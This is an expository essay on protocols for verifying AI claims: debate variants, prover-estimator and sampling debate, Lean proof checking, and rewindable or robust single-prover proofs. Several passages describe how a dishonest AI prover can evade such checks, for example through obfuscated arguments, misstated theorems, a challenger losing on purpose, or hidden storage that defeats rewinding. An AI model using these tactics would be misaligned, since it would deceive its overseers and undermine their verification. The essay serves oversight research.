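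The work becomes manageable when the provers know enough about the models. If the inputs have 1,000 bits but each of the two models uses only 10 of them, and everyone knows which ones, then at most 20 bits matter, and the provers can check all of the roughly one million combinations. So calling a prover "honest" in refereed learning can presuppose computing power, access to the truth or prior knowledge of the models.

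### Proofs that a machine checks

Formal mathematics is the extreme case, where the prover's sincerity doesn't matter. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, every step of a proof is precise enough for a small program called the kernel to check. The prover sends one message, the proof, and the kernel accepts or rejects it.

On December 2, 2026, Anthropic released a Lean proof, which an internal version of its model Claude had found, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns operators, which are bounded linear rules for transforming Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether every such operator maps some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. The model constructed one that does not.

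*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent check in which the auditors rebuilt the proof from its source files, about 3,750 lines of Lean, and ran it through three separately written kernels. All three accepted the proof, which uses only Lean's three standard axioms. They would have accepted the same proof even if the model had thought its construction was flawed or had intended to deceive its users.

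Sincerity would not have helped a verifier much here anyway. The mathematicians Per Enflo and Charles Neville had each posted a paper in 2023 claiming to prove that every such operator does have an invariant subspace. Enflo was an expert who had constructed a famous counterexample for a broader class of spaces in the 1980s. There is no reason to doubt that both men believed their results, but those results contradict the theorem that the kernels accepted.

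The protocol did require the ability to find the proof. There was no program to run, and no known algorithm whose running time could serve as a standard. A less capable model would have had nothing to send, and the question would have stayed open. A proof's length also need not affect whether the checker accepts it. Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, from November 2026, runs to 17.4 million lines, and Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that six checkers accepted it.

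The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the reader thinks it means. In October 2026, according to Novaknown, about 38 of 290 machine-checked files from OpenAI did not state the theorem the accompanying paper claimed. If the prover writes both the statement and the proof, it can mislead the verifier, carelessly or deliberately, with a proof that the kernel accepts.

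A verifier can guard against this by reading the statement, which is usually far shorter than the proof. The auditors of the invariant subspace proof expanded every definition in its statement to confirm that it concerned Hilbert space, since counterexamples for other spaces were already known. They also deleted the requirement that the subspace be closed, which makes the theorem false, and confirmed that Lean then rejected the proof. A question that depends on human judgement has no formal statement to inspect, though some single-prover protocols can handle such questions by treating the judgement as an oracle.

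## Defending a true claim in debate

In a debate, the judge checks only the point on which the two AI systems end up disagreeing. By convention, Alice defends a claim and Bob challenges it. The honest side is Alice if the claim is true and Bob if it is false.

In debate, both completeness and soundness depend on an honest debater, whereas in a single-prover system only completeness depends on an honest prover. Completeness means that Alice has a strategy that wins with a true claim whatever Bob does, and soundness means that Bob has a strategy that defeats a false claim whatever Alice does. Debate protocols differ mainly in how much ability these strategies require.

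### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the original debate game in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Each debater gives an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the one who said the most true and useful things. In one of their examples, the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees only the line of argument that two strong opponents chose to pursue, not every consideration for and against each place.

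Each debater chooses which answer to defend, and both may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would be the best strategy because, they claimed, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treated this as a question for experiments to settle.

"AI Safety via Debate" also models the judge as a polynomial-time algorithm and the debaters as having unlimited computing power. With perfect play, debate can then settle every question in PSPACE, the same class that a single all-powerful prover can handle. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 prime numbers below a million, when there are 78,498. The debaters repeatedly halve the disputed range, as the provers do in refereed learning, and after 20 rounds only one number remains, which the judge tests for primality.

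Here too, the challenger has to know which half is wrong, so Bob must count the primes himself. This is easy up to a million, but up to a 100-digit number, the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take about 10^50 steps.

With debaters this powerful, the judge has very little to do. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a computation laid out as a circuit of gates that each combine two bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice and three of Alice's bits, which comes to 33 bits for a circuit of about a billion gates. Alice still has to evaluate every gate, and Bob has to check them.

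Irving and colleagues did not expect real debaters to be all-powerful. They wanted two debaters of equal strength, for instance two copies of one model, because a much stronger debater might tell lies that the other could not refute. They also suggested letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which they wrote would make an intentional lie trivial to discover, "if not to refute". They said the judge should reward a debater who admits not knowing the answer, but only if the debater can also argue successfully that the ignorance is justified. Otherwise a debater could avoid every hard question by pleading ignorance.

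### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* (2020) reports on debates they ran with human debaters and judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument whose fatal error was very hard to find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and their simplest illustration uses prime numbers.

A computer can show that a number is composite without finding any of its factors. By Fermat's little theorem, if 91 were prime, dividing 2^90 by 91 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 64, so 91 is composite, but the calculation does not reveal its factors, 7 and 13. Refined versions of this test work quickly on numbers with hundreds of digits, whereas no known method for ordinary computers can factor such numbers in a feasible time.

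Barnes and Christiano use the example of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers made by multiplying two large primes. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime. She splits the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into a lower and an upper half, and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he knows that one of these subclaims is false, but he doesn't know which, and Alice may not either. If Bob could always pick the right half, he could factor RSA-2048 in about a thousand choices. If he picks at random, he will almost certainly end up at a candidate that is not a factor, and Alice wins.

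Bob is sincere and correct here, and he follows the protocol. He loses because the protocol also requires him to find the flaw in an argument that his opponent designed.

If Bob can win by showing that some step must be wrong, without saying which, Alice can lose while defending a true claim. Suppose she says, truthfully, that RSA-2048 is composite, and argues that a certain lemma is true and that it implies her test is reliable. A dishonest Bob can say that one of these steps is wrong but that he doesn't know which. If they expand the argument further, the judge sees much the same thing as in a debate over an obfuscated argument for a false claim. In both, the argument is long, one debater says it is probably sound, and the other says it contains a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so is almost every step in the obfuscated one. False claims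 therefore win if the judge requires Bob to find the flaw, while long but true arguments lose if the judge doesn't.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, since the honest debater might convince the judge that finding factors is hard and checking the proof is easy. They were more worried about ordinary questions. For all the physics problems in their experiments, such as one about icebergs, they could build obfuscated arguments that they could not tell apart from honest ones. To build one, a debater starts with any answer, true or false, and chooses a substantial subclaim that would support it and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and implies the answer, then does the same for the subclaim, and so on. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true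 or has many false assumptions to draw on.

The honest arguments were not much easier to judge. In one partly expanded tree of about 30 claims, the largest disagreement over any final claim was between roughly 100% and 96% confidence. To favour the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

An expert's own reasons may not help either. A physicist may see at once that an answer is wrong, using concepts built up over years, while the opponent argues in steps that a layperson can follow but that don't match those concepts. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when the honest debater has limited computing power, we can essentially trust only conclusions that the debater could verify with its own resources.

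### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires both debaters, Alice and Bob, to run in polynomial time when they are honest, but sets no limit on a dishonest opponent's computing time. The judge must accept a true claim with probability above one half and a false claim with probability below one half. Repeating the debate widens the gap between these probabilities.

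One simple debate protocol applies to a program with T steps, some of which are questions for a human. Alice writes out the whole run, including her predictions of the human's answers. Bob runs the program too and names a step that Alice got wrong. The judge checks only that step, so a person answers at most one question. In cross-examination, the judge can also question a fresh copy of a debater that has not seen the debate so far. An honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, or about 30 billion for a program of a billion steps.

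Obfuscation fails against this protocol because every step of the argument is written out, and Bob can check them all.

A second protocol allows for judges who are unsure or disagree with one another. For example, Alice might be asked to review studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any with a clear methodological flaw. Suppose she omits a study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find such a flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters judge the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to 75%.

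The number of human judgements in this protocol is independent of T, but it isn't small. It depends on a number K, defined so that shifting all the human probabilities by a small amount shifts the final probability by less than K times as much. With K = 1, the constants in the published protocol call for about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. (The version that the researchers checked in Lean has different constants.)

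An honest debater needs three things in doubly-efficient debate:

- It has to predict human judgements very accurately at every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this assumption may attribute too much power to AI systems.
- If the question is one of finding a solution, it needs the solution in hand. When a researcher asks for a plan to find out whether caffeine helps, the plan and its justification are a witness, and the time limit applies to debaters who already have it.
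- It has to be able to write the entire argument in steps that a person could check. A model that spots a bad contract clause from long experience may have no such argument of feasible length.

For the last of these, the same researchers later gave the example of an AI system that proposes a large change to software. The system would have to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. In the original game, the two sides could have gone straight to one disputed function.

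### Probabilities in place of a located flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to splitting a claim into parts but changed Bob's job. He no longer has to say which subclaim is false. He only estimates how likely the subclaims are to be true. The version of July 2026, which corrects an error in the first one, works as follows:

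1. Alice says whether the main claim is true, and Bob gives a probability that it is.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into q subclaims, whose answers determine the verdict on the claim by an agreed rule, such as "all of them must be true" or "most of them must be true".
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of answers to the subclaims.
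4. The protocol draws one combination at random from Bob's distribution and applies the rule to it. Alice gains if the verdict differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim and the probability Bob has given it.
6. After d rounds, a human judges the subclaim that remains, and Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from that judgement.

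Alice also gets a small payment at the start if a random draw from Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. Bob's payoff is always the negative of hers. The stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round, so Bob loses more from an error exposed late in the debate than he gained from it earlier.

Alice and Bob debate the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime, which is split into 100 subclaims, each that no factor lies in a particular range up to the square root. Bob runs a quick primality test and gives the main claim a probability of zero. He then states that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so each is 99% likely to be true. Any random draw from this distribution contains one false subclaim, which agrees with his estimate for the main claim, so Alice gains nothing. She then picks a range, and as far as she can tell, 99% is the right probability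 that it contains no factor. If she splits that range into 100 again, Bob's probabilities rise to 99.99%. He never finds the factor, but Alice cannot show that any of his probabilities is wrong.

Bob has to give probabilities for combinations of answers, because giving a separate probability for each subclaim would lead him to contradict himself. If he treated the 100 subclaims as independent, each with a 99% chance of being true, the probability that all of them are true would be about 37%, but his first estimate was zero.

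### What the prover must know

Alice's task is harder. Two conditions have to hold before she can count on winning with a true claim.

The first is 𝒜-provability, where 𝒜 is the set of strategies available to Alice, for instance all neural networks of a certain size. A way of splitting up questions is 𝒜-provable with probability 1 − γ if a single strategy in 𝒜 correctly answers the main question, every subclaim and the smallest pieces of the underlying proof for at least a fraction 1 − γ of the questions. Such a strategy makes honest play simple. Alice says that Bob's probability is too low when the current claim is true and too high when it is false, then moves to the subclaim on which he is furthest from the truth. So the honest prover must answer correctly at every level of the argument. A model that answers the main question correctly from experience but cannot answer the subclaims does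 not qualify.

The second condition is ρ-stability. Suppose Bob gets each subclaim wrong with probability at most ε. The split is ρ-stable if the verdict on the main claim is then wrong with probability at most ρ·ε, for every ε and however his errors are correlated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a drug that counts as effective if most studies support it. If 60 of 90 studies do, Bob would have to misjudge at least 15 of the 60 to overturn the majority. The lowest error rate per study that always changes the verdict is 1/4, which occurs when he misjudges a random 15 of the 60, so ρ = 4.

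If the claim instead rests on 100 steps that must all be right, putting one error in a randomly chosen step always changes the verdict. Each step is then wrong with a probability of only 1/100, so ρ = 100.

Stability is required because a dishonest Bob could otherwise copy the honest Bob of the RSA example. Suppose Alice has a true claim that rests on 100 steps, all of which she knows are correct. Bob gives the claim a probability of zero and each step a probability of 99%. Whichever step Alice picks, Bob is off by only one percentage point, and if that step is split in the same way, he is off by only a hundredth of a point. With ρ = 4, giving the true claim a probability of zero forces Bob to be wrong by at least 25 points on some subclaim, and Alice can pick that one.

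Stability can be too easy to achieve on its own, so it has to be paired with 𝒜-provability, as Irving explained in a discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain account of the first version. An argument can be made stable by rewriting it with polynomials over a finite number system, much as the sumcheck protocol does, which creates a great deal of redundant evidence. But the debaters may be unable to work out the answers to the new subclaims.

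### The two guarantees and their price

Theorem 6.1 has two halves. In both, n is the length of the question in bits.

- Completeness: Suppose the split is 𝒜-provable with probability at least 1 − γ, and ρ-stable under the same strategy with probability at least 1 − γ. Then Alice has a strategy in 𝒜 that, for at least a fraction 1 − 2γ of the questions, earns her an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any Bob, whatever his computing power.
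- Soundness: For any strategy of Alice's and any η > 0, there is a Bob who holds her average payoff to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η, where P is the proportion of questions she answers correctly. This Bob needs on the order of q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η² operations, and each operation may be a call to Alice's own strategy.

Soundness doesn't require stability or 𝒜-provability. A suitable Bob exists even if Alice makes a false argument as unstable and hard to evaluate as she likes. If a true argument is unstable, Alice may fail to get it accepted.

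Take two subclaims per round, ρ = 2 and three rounds. An honest and capable Alice earns at least 1/2^4 = 1/16, or 0.0625. Set η to a tenth of that, 1/160. An Alice who answers half the questions correctly then earns at most 0.0375 on average, and only an Alice who is right at least 90% of the time can match the honest payoff. Ignoring constant factors, the bound on Bob's work is

2 × 2^6 × n × 3² × 160² ≈ 3 × 10^7 × n.

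For a question of 1,000 bits, or a sentence of about 125 characters, this comes to 30 billion operations. A tree with two branches and three levels has only eight final claims, so a person could check them all. The protocol saves human effort when the trees are deep and ρ is much smaller than q, but the factor 2^(3q), which is about 10^89 for 99 subclaims, rules out large values of q. These figures are upper bounds from a proof, and a trained estimator might need far less computation.

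Bob's probabilities only have to be such that Alice can't distinguish them from the truth, even if they are inaccurate by some outside standard. This means that, averaged over the questions, no test she could run gives a noticeably different result on a draw from Bob's distribution than on the true answers. The proof constructs such a Bob by starting with equal probabilities, finding a test that Alice could use to tell them from the truth, correcting the probabilities, and repeating until no such test remains. The number of corrections is limited, so the resulting Bob is not too large.

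Nobody can actually carry out this construction, because every correction uses the true answers. The theorem establishes that a good enough estimator exists, and people who want to use the protocol have to hope that training finds one. (Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, report experiments in which it did not.)

The estimator also has to know whatever the prover knows. One reader of the 2025 post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving replied that the two are supposed to be similar models, with Bob able to see Alice's context or thoughts, and that the protocol should not be expected to work if Alice is stronger or very different. Under the payoff rule, a better-informed Alice can gain by exposing her own false argument. Suppose that she chose the two factors of a large number herself, claims that the number is prime, and steers the debate to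 the range with the smaller factor. Bob gives that subclaim 99%, then gives the next one 99.99%. At the end, Alice says that his probability is too high, the human finds the factor, and she receives nearly 1, compared with 1/16 for honest play in the example above.

### How many true arguments are stable?

Barnes praised the formal work in the same discussion but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for debate. She had always seen the difficulty as one of completeness. Anyone can avoid accepting false arguments by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to still accept the true ones that look just like them. She thought the protocol does not solve the examples in her original post, because it excludes arguments in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. The corrected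 definition lets an error grow by a factor ρ at each level, so it technically admits such a proof with ρ = q, but then the protocol has no advantage over searching the whole tree.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that two debaters may both know a true answer and still have only unstable arguments for it. They suggest that debaters could write mathematical subclaims as Lean proofs and use probabilities for the rest. They also argue that, for other kinds of claim, enough independent evidence for each part can make an unstable argument stable, since a majority of independent witnesses is unlikely to be wrong.

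However, the protocol doesn't check that the evidence is independent. If 30 studies supporting a drug all used the same faulty data set, they would count as 30 pieces of evidence instead of one. A debate that relies on majorities for its stability therefore needs independent evidence for safety as well as for getting true claims accepted.

### A challenger who samples

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, published a protocol in October that handles the same class of problems and makes Bob's job much easier. He doesn't have to find the flaw or estimate any probabilities about the subject. Each round goes as follows:

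1. Alice splits the current claim into subclaims and answers each of them. Put through the agreed rule, her answers must yield the verdict that she is defending.
2. Bob calculates how sensitive the verdict is to errors in her answers. If the result is above a fixed limit ρ, Alice loses immediately.
3. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and that subclaim becomes the next claim.

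After d rounds a human judges the claim that is left, and Alice wins if she answered it correctly.

The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the theory of how many queries an algorithm has to make. Bob gives each subclaim a weight so that any set of errors that would change the verdict has a total weight of at least 1. The smallest possible sum of all the weights is the fractional block sensitivity. In the drug example, he gives a weight of 1/15 to each of the 60 studies that Alice says support the drug and none to the others. Any set of errors that overturns the majority includes at least 15 of the 60, so its weight is at least 1, and all the weights add up to 4. This is the same 4 as before, since a split is ρ-stable exactly when its fractional block sensitivity at the true answers is at most ρ.

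Bob then picks a study with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose Alice's claim is false. Her answers give the wrong verdict and the correct answers would give the right one, so her errors together change the verdict. They carry at least 1 of the total weight of 4, so Bob picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/4. In general, this probability is at least 1/ρ in each round, so an error survives to the end, where the human catches it, with probability at least 1/ρ^d.

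With ρ = 4 and three rounds, Bob has at least a 1/64 chance of catching a false claim in each debate. An honest Alice who knows all the answers never loses, so the judge can repeat the debate and reject the claim if Alice loses once. The chance that Alice defends a false claim through k debates without losing is at most (63/64)^k, which falls below 1% at k = 293. Each debate takes one human judgement, while the full tree, with 90 branches at each of three levels, has 729,000 final claims.

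The number of debates depends heavily on how large a majority Alice claims. The table assumes 90 subclaims at each of three levels and the same majority throughout:

| Subclaims that Alice says are true | Errors needed to change the verdict | ρ | Chance of catching a false claim in one debate | Debates needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 45 | 2 | 1 in 8 | 35 |
| 60 | 15 | 4 | 1 in 64 | 293 |
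| 50 | 5 | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 4,603 |
| 46 | 1 | 46 | 1 in 97,336 | about 448,000 |

If the limit is ρ = 4, Alice automatically loses if she uses the arguments in the last two rows, even if they are true. Li and colleagues consider this reasonable for questions of human judgement, since one should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements at every step and fails if any one of them is wrong. Whoever runs the debate can raise the limit, but the debate then needs more repetitions.

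Bob only needs to follow the protocol. He has to understand the structure of the argument well enough to calculate the weights, but he doesn't need an opinion on whether any study is sound. For a majority vote, a short program with a random number generator could play his part. Alice gains nothing from being much cleverer than Bob, because the 1/ρ^d bound holds for any strategy she uses. The prover-estimator protocol, by contrast, relies on the two being closely matched.

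Li and colleagues did not make Alice's task easier to the same degree. To be sure of winning with a true claim, she still needs a split with low sensitivity and the correct answer to every subclaim that Bob might pick. If she is right about the drug but wrong about one of the 60 studies, Bob may choose that study, and she will then probably lose. A single loss therefore doesn't prove that she lied, since she may have been unable to defend a true claim.

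### Best replies and dominant strategies

The two protocols offer different kinds of assurance that honest play is a good strategy. Li and colleagues prove that honest and correct play is dominant for both debaters in their game, meaning that it does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other player does. Bob's strategy is written down in advance, and he can use it without knowing anything about Alice.

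Prover-estimator debate has a weaker guarantee, based on a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which Alice commits to a strategy and Bob sees it and replies as well as possible. For every dishonest strategy, Bob has a reply that holds down Alice's payoff, but the reply may differ from one strategy to another. By Theorem 6.2, if the split is 𝒜-provable and ρ-stable, each on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, then in every such equilibrium (allowing for small departures from best play) Alice answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 2 and three rounds, each condition may fail on at most one question in 1,600, and Alice is then right more than 95% of the time.

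The difference matters for training. Suppose Alice hides her flaws at random among 100 subclaims, and Bob has learned to assign each a 99% probability of being correct. If Alice starts putting the flaw in the last subclaim every time, his estimate for that subclaim is badly wrong until he adapts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always trains against something close to his best reply. In the newer protocol, Bob's weights already cover every place where a decisive flaw could be.

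The guarantees also differ in scope. The equilibrium result for prover-estimator debate is an average over a distribution of questions, so it can hold even if Alice is always wrong on some rare kind of question. The newer protocol's bound of 1/ρ^d holds for each individual question, which is useful to someone who needs the answer to one important question.

Li and colleagues also show that no other protocol could do much better under the same assumptions. Suppose that every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, that the final claims are all different, and that human judgement is an oracle the challenger can learn about only by asking. Then reaching the right verdict with probability at least 1 − δ takes at least (1 − 2δ)·ρ^d oracle answers, including those Bob obtains for himself. For ρ = 4, three rounds and 99% reliability, the minimum is 63 answers, compared with the 293 debates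 above.

A protocol that goes further would have to drop one of these assumptions. It might have Bob use his ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which the sampling protocol doesn't use. Or it might rely on human judgements having some internal structure, so that the answer to one question gives information about the answers to others. Li and colleagues doubt that the strongest methods of this kind from the theory of interactive proofs would work for people, because the verifier would more or less need to be able to read the code that implements human judgement.

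## Protocols that do not assume a truthful prover

Even in the sampling debate, where Bob needs no opinion about the subject, the client relies on him to try to win, because false claims get through if he loses on purpose. Debate needs equal ability, the right incentives, and one truthful model. The last requirement worries Chen and colleagues most, because it rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which may not hold in a given setting. Guan and colleagues add that people need oversight most when they don't know whether they can trust any model.

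A single-prover protocol avoids this problem because its soundness condition covers every strategy the prover might use. But sumcheck and its relatives need the whole computation written as a formula, which nobody can do for a lawyer's judgement. Such tasks need a proof system that relativizes, meaning that its guarantees hold whatever the oracle is. The original debate result relativizes, but Shamir's theorem about single provers does not. Chen and colleagues quote the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team as saying that an interactive proof "must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety.

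### Why one prover is not enough for every computation

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, proved that no single-prover protocol can efficiently verify all computations that query a random oracle. In the random oracle model (ROM), the oracle is a function chosen at random. For any time limit t, some computation of about t steps has no protocol in which the verifier makes far fewer than t oracle queries. This holds even if the parties exchange many messages, the verifier sometimes errs, and soundness only has to hold against cheating provers that make a limited number of queries.

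For example, suppose a client wants to know whether the number of "yes" answers to a million oracle questions is odd or even. The client uses a protocol that accepts true claims from the honest prover with probability at least 2/3 and false claims with probability at most 1/3. A cheating prover can pick one of the million questions at random, pretend that the oracle gave the opposite answer, and otherwise follow the honest prover's strategy.

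If the altered answer were real, the cheater's claim would be true and the verifier would accept with probability at least 2/3. In reality the claim is false, but the verifier sees the same messages and the same oracle answers unless it happens to query the altered question. If it makes q queries, the chance that it does so is at most q/1,000,000. It therefore accepts the false claim with probability at least 2/3 − q/1,000,000. To reduce its probability of accepting to 1/3, it must make at least a third of a million queries.

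Debate avoids the difficulty because Bob can point out the altered answer, and the judge can then check it with one query. Bob can do this only because he has the answers to all million questions.

### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by restricting the computations. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle answers change. If the output is the majority answer and 600,000 of a million answers are "yes", changing any 99,999 of them leaves the output the same, so ε is just under 0.1. The odd-or-even computation has no robustness. When later questions depend on earlier answers, a changed answer can also change the questions that follow, and the output must still stay the same.

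Suppose a model reports a false output for an ε-robust computation, together with a list of oracle answers that does lead to that output. Then more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be false. With ε = 0.05, a randomly chosen answer is false with probability above 5%, so the chance that 90 random checks all miss is at most

0.95^90 ≈ 0.0099,

which is just under 1%. The client needs 90 checks whether the list has ten thousand answers or ten million. With ε = 0.01 it needs 459.

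The model must fix its answers before it learns which ones the client will check, and the client has to know that the output follows from them. Chen and colleagues' most efficient protocol for robust computations does both with cryptography:

1. The model runs the whole computation and commits to its list of questions and answers with a Merkle tree, the hierarchy of hashes that servers use in refereed delegation.
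2. Using a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992, it gives a short proof that it knows a list which matches the commitment and leads to the claimed output. This step doesn't involve the oracle, so the impossibility result doesn't apply.
3. The client picks 2/ε positions at random, and the model reveals the questions and answers there.
4. The client puts those questions to the oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

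With ε = 0.05 the client checks 40 answers, and the chance that every check misses an error is at most about 13%. Repeating the protocol lowers that chance. The client's running time depends on the length of the input and on 1/ε, but barely on the size of the computation. Soundness holds only against provers that cannot break the hash function. Chen and colleagues also give protocols without that limitation, but in those the client's work grows with the number of oracle answers.

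Chen and colleagues think robustness is natural where the oracle is human judgement, because people make mistakes and an output that depends on a few of their answers means little. Where a computation is not robust, they suggest adding redundancy, for instance by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

This works less well for their own example, checking that every passage of a long contract is correct. If a contract has 400 clauses, a single false answer can change the verdict, and a client who samples clauses has to check 396 of them to find one bad clause with 99% probability. Asking 25 lawyers about every clause protects against scattered mistakes, but 13 false answers about the same clause still change the verdict. Those 13 are only 0.13% of the 10,000 answers, so the client would have to check roughly 3,000 answers to find one of them with the same probability. That is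 far more than the 400 answers one lawyer would give about the whole contract.

The client also has to know ε in advance, because the protocol doesn't test it. If the client assumes ε is 0.05 but the output depends on only 1% of the answers, 90 checks can miss a false claim about 40% of the time.

### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues achieve the same thing without hash functions. They observe that the verifier often controls the machine running the model, so it can save and restore the model's state. In a rewindable proof, the verifier may return the prover to any earlier point in the conversation and continue from there.

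Suppose a model reports that 600,000 of a million answers are "yes" when only 400,000 are. To check its record, the client needs the running totals after questions 500,000 and 500,001, and the answer to question 500,001. If the model can see all three requests, it can make up numbers that fit together. So the client saves the model's state once the record is settled, and restores that state before each request. The model then has no trace of the earlier requests and can't adapt its replies to them. Its reply to each possible request is already fixed, as if it had written them all down in advance.

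A false record could still contain only one bad step among a million, and a few requests would probably miss it. The protocol therefore has the model encode its record with an error-correcting code, which makes the encodings of any two different records differ in a large share of positions, so a few readings are enough. The client then checks a random sample of the oracle answers as before.

The honest prover's work grows in proportion to the size of the computation, and soundness holds against cheaters with unlimited computing power. The client first reads the description of the computation, which takes time roughly proportional to its size, but the client can reuse that work for every later input. After that, the client's time depends on the lengths of the input and output and on 1/ε.

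Guan and colleagues question whether people should oversee AI with methods that rest on unproved cryptographic assumptions. They cite recent AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute a standard assumption about how hard satisfiability is. They also cite a faster algorithm for the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, which works only if those results are right. Chen and colleagues' protocol for robust computations relies on hash functions, which that algorithm doesn't break. Avoiding cryptography also saves time. On an ordinary computation with no oracle, Guan and colleagues' prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times as fast as Flock, a leading proof system that uses hash commitments. One reason is that their protocol can use a lower security level, because a cheater gets only one attempt per run and the verifier sees it, whereas a cheater using Flock can keep trying in private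 until an attempt works.

Instead of rewinding the model, the client could use two copies of it that cannot communicate. One copy answers the client's requests, and the other answers one of them again as a check. This gives a much weaker guarantee. If a rewindable protocol makes 100 requests and accepts a false claim at most a third of the time, the two-copy version is only guaranteed to accept a false claim at most 99.3% of the time, so the client would have to repeat it many more times.

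The guarantee covers only provers that the client can rewind completely. Guan and colleagues stress that soundness fails if the prover has storage that the client doesn't restore. A model that can write to a file could record each request, read its notes after the state is restored, and go back to inventing numbers that fit. The saved state also has to include the model's source of random numbers. If the model is an agent with file and web access, the client would have to cut off or restore everything it can write to. A customer who uses a model over the internet usually can't do this, though the company that runs the model might be able to.

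These conditions concern the model's surroundings, and the client can check them without knowing anything about the model's motives.

### An experiment with handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues had used the same collection for debates in which the judge saw only a few pixels. Guan and colleagues trained a similar judge, which sees six nonzero pixels and names the right digit 59.4% of the time when the pixels are chosen at random. This judge serves as the oracle. Given six pixels and a candidate digit, it answers "yes" if it would name that digit.

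The computation queries the oracle on many random six-pixel views of one image and outputs whether most of the answers favor the candidate digit. Guan and colleagues used 50 images and varied the number of views from 256 to 67,108,864. The chance of accepting a false result was at most about one in a trillion. The table shows medians. "Direct evaluation" means running the whole computation without a prover, and the last two columns give multiples of that time.

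| Oracle questions in the computation | Oracle queries by the verifier | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 65,536 | 76 | 14.9 µs | 46.2× | 117× |
| 4,194,304 | 76 | 0.95 ms | 1.17× | 60.9× |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39× | 59.2× |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12× | 58.8× |

The verifier made a median of about 76 queries, and the median stayed between 74 and 80 at every size because the median robustness stayed between 0.30 and 0.32. At the largest size, it made 840,000 times fewer queries than the computation itself. The verifier ran faster than direct evaluation only above about seven million questions. That comparison is unfavourable to the protocol because direct evaluation looked up stored oracle answers in a table. If every answer came from a person or a large model, the number of queries would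 matter far more than the arithmetic.

The experiment measured resource use with an ordinary program as the prover, so it gives no evidence on whether a language model could play that part. Guan and colleagues also tested only selected images, the first 50 for which the smallest computation accepted the correct digit and had a robustness of at least 1/8. They did not count the resources needed to save and restore the prover's state, though with a real model every restoration means copying that state.

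They also point out a more basic limitation. For a simple majority, the verifier could estimate the result without a prover by sampling about as many views as it checks in the protocol. The protocol is useful for computations that process the oracle's answers further or choose later questions based on earlier answers, and their test did neither. Such a computation must also be robust, which rules out many that depend on every step. How widely these protocols save human effort therefore depends on how many tasks fall between the simple polls that need no prover and the long chains of judgement that no single prover can prove efficiently.

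### Oracles with signatures or algebraic structure

Other protocols drop the robustness requirement but make stronger assumptions about the oracle. In Chen and colleagues' second approach, the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The model commits to a polynomial G that encodes its questions and a polynomial F that encodes the answers. The client picks a random point u and checks with a single query that F(u) equals the oracle's value at G(u). If any listed answer is false, the two values differ at almost every point.

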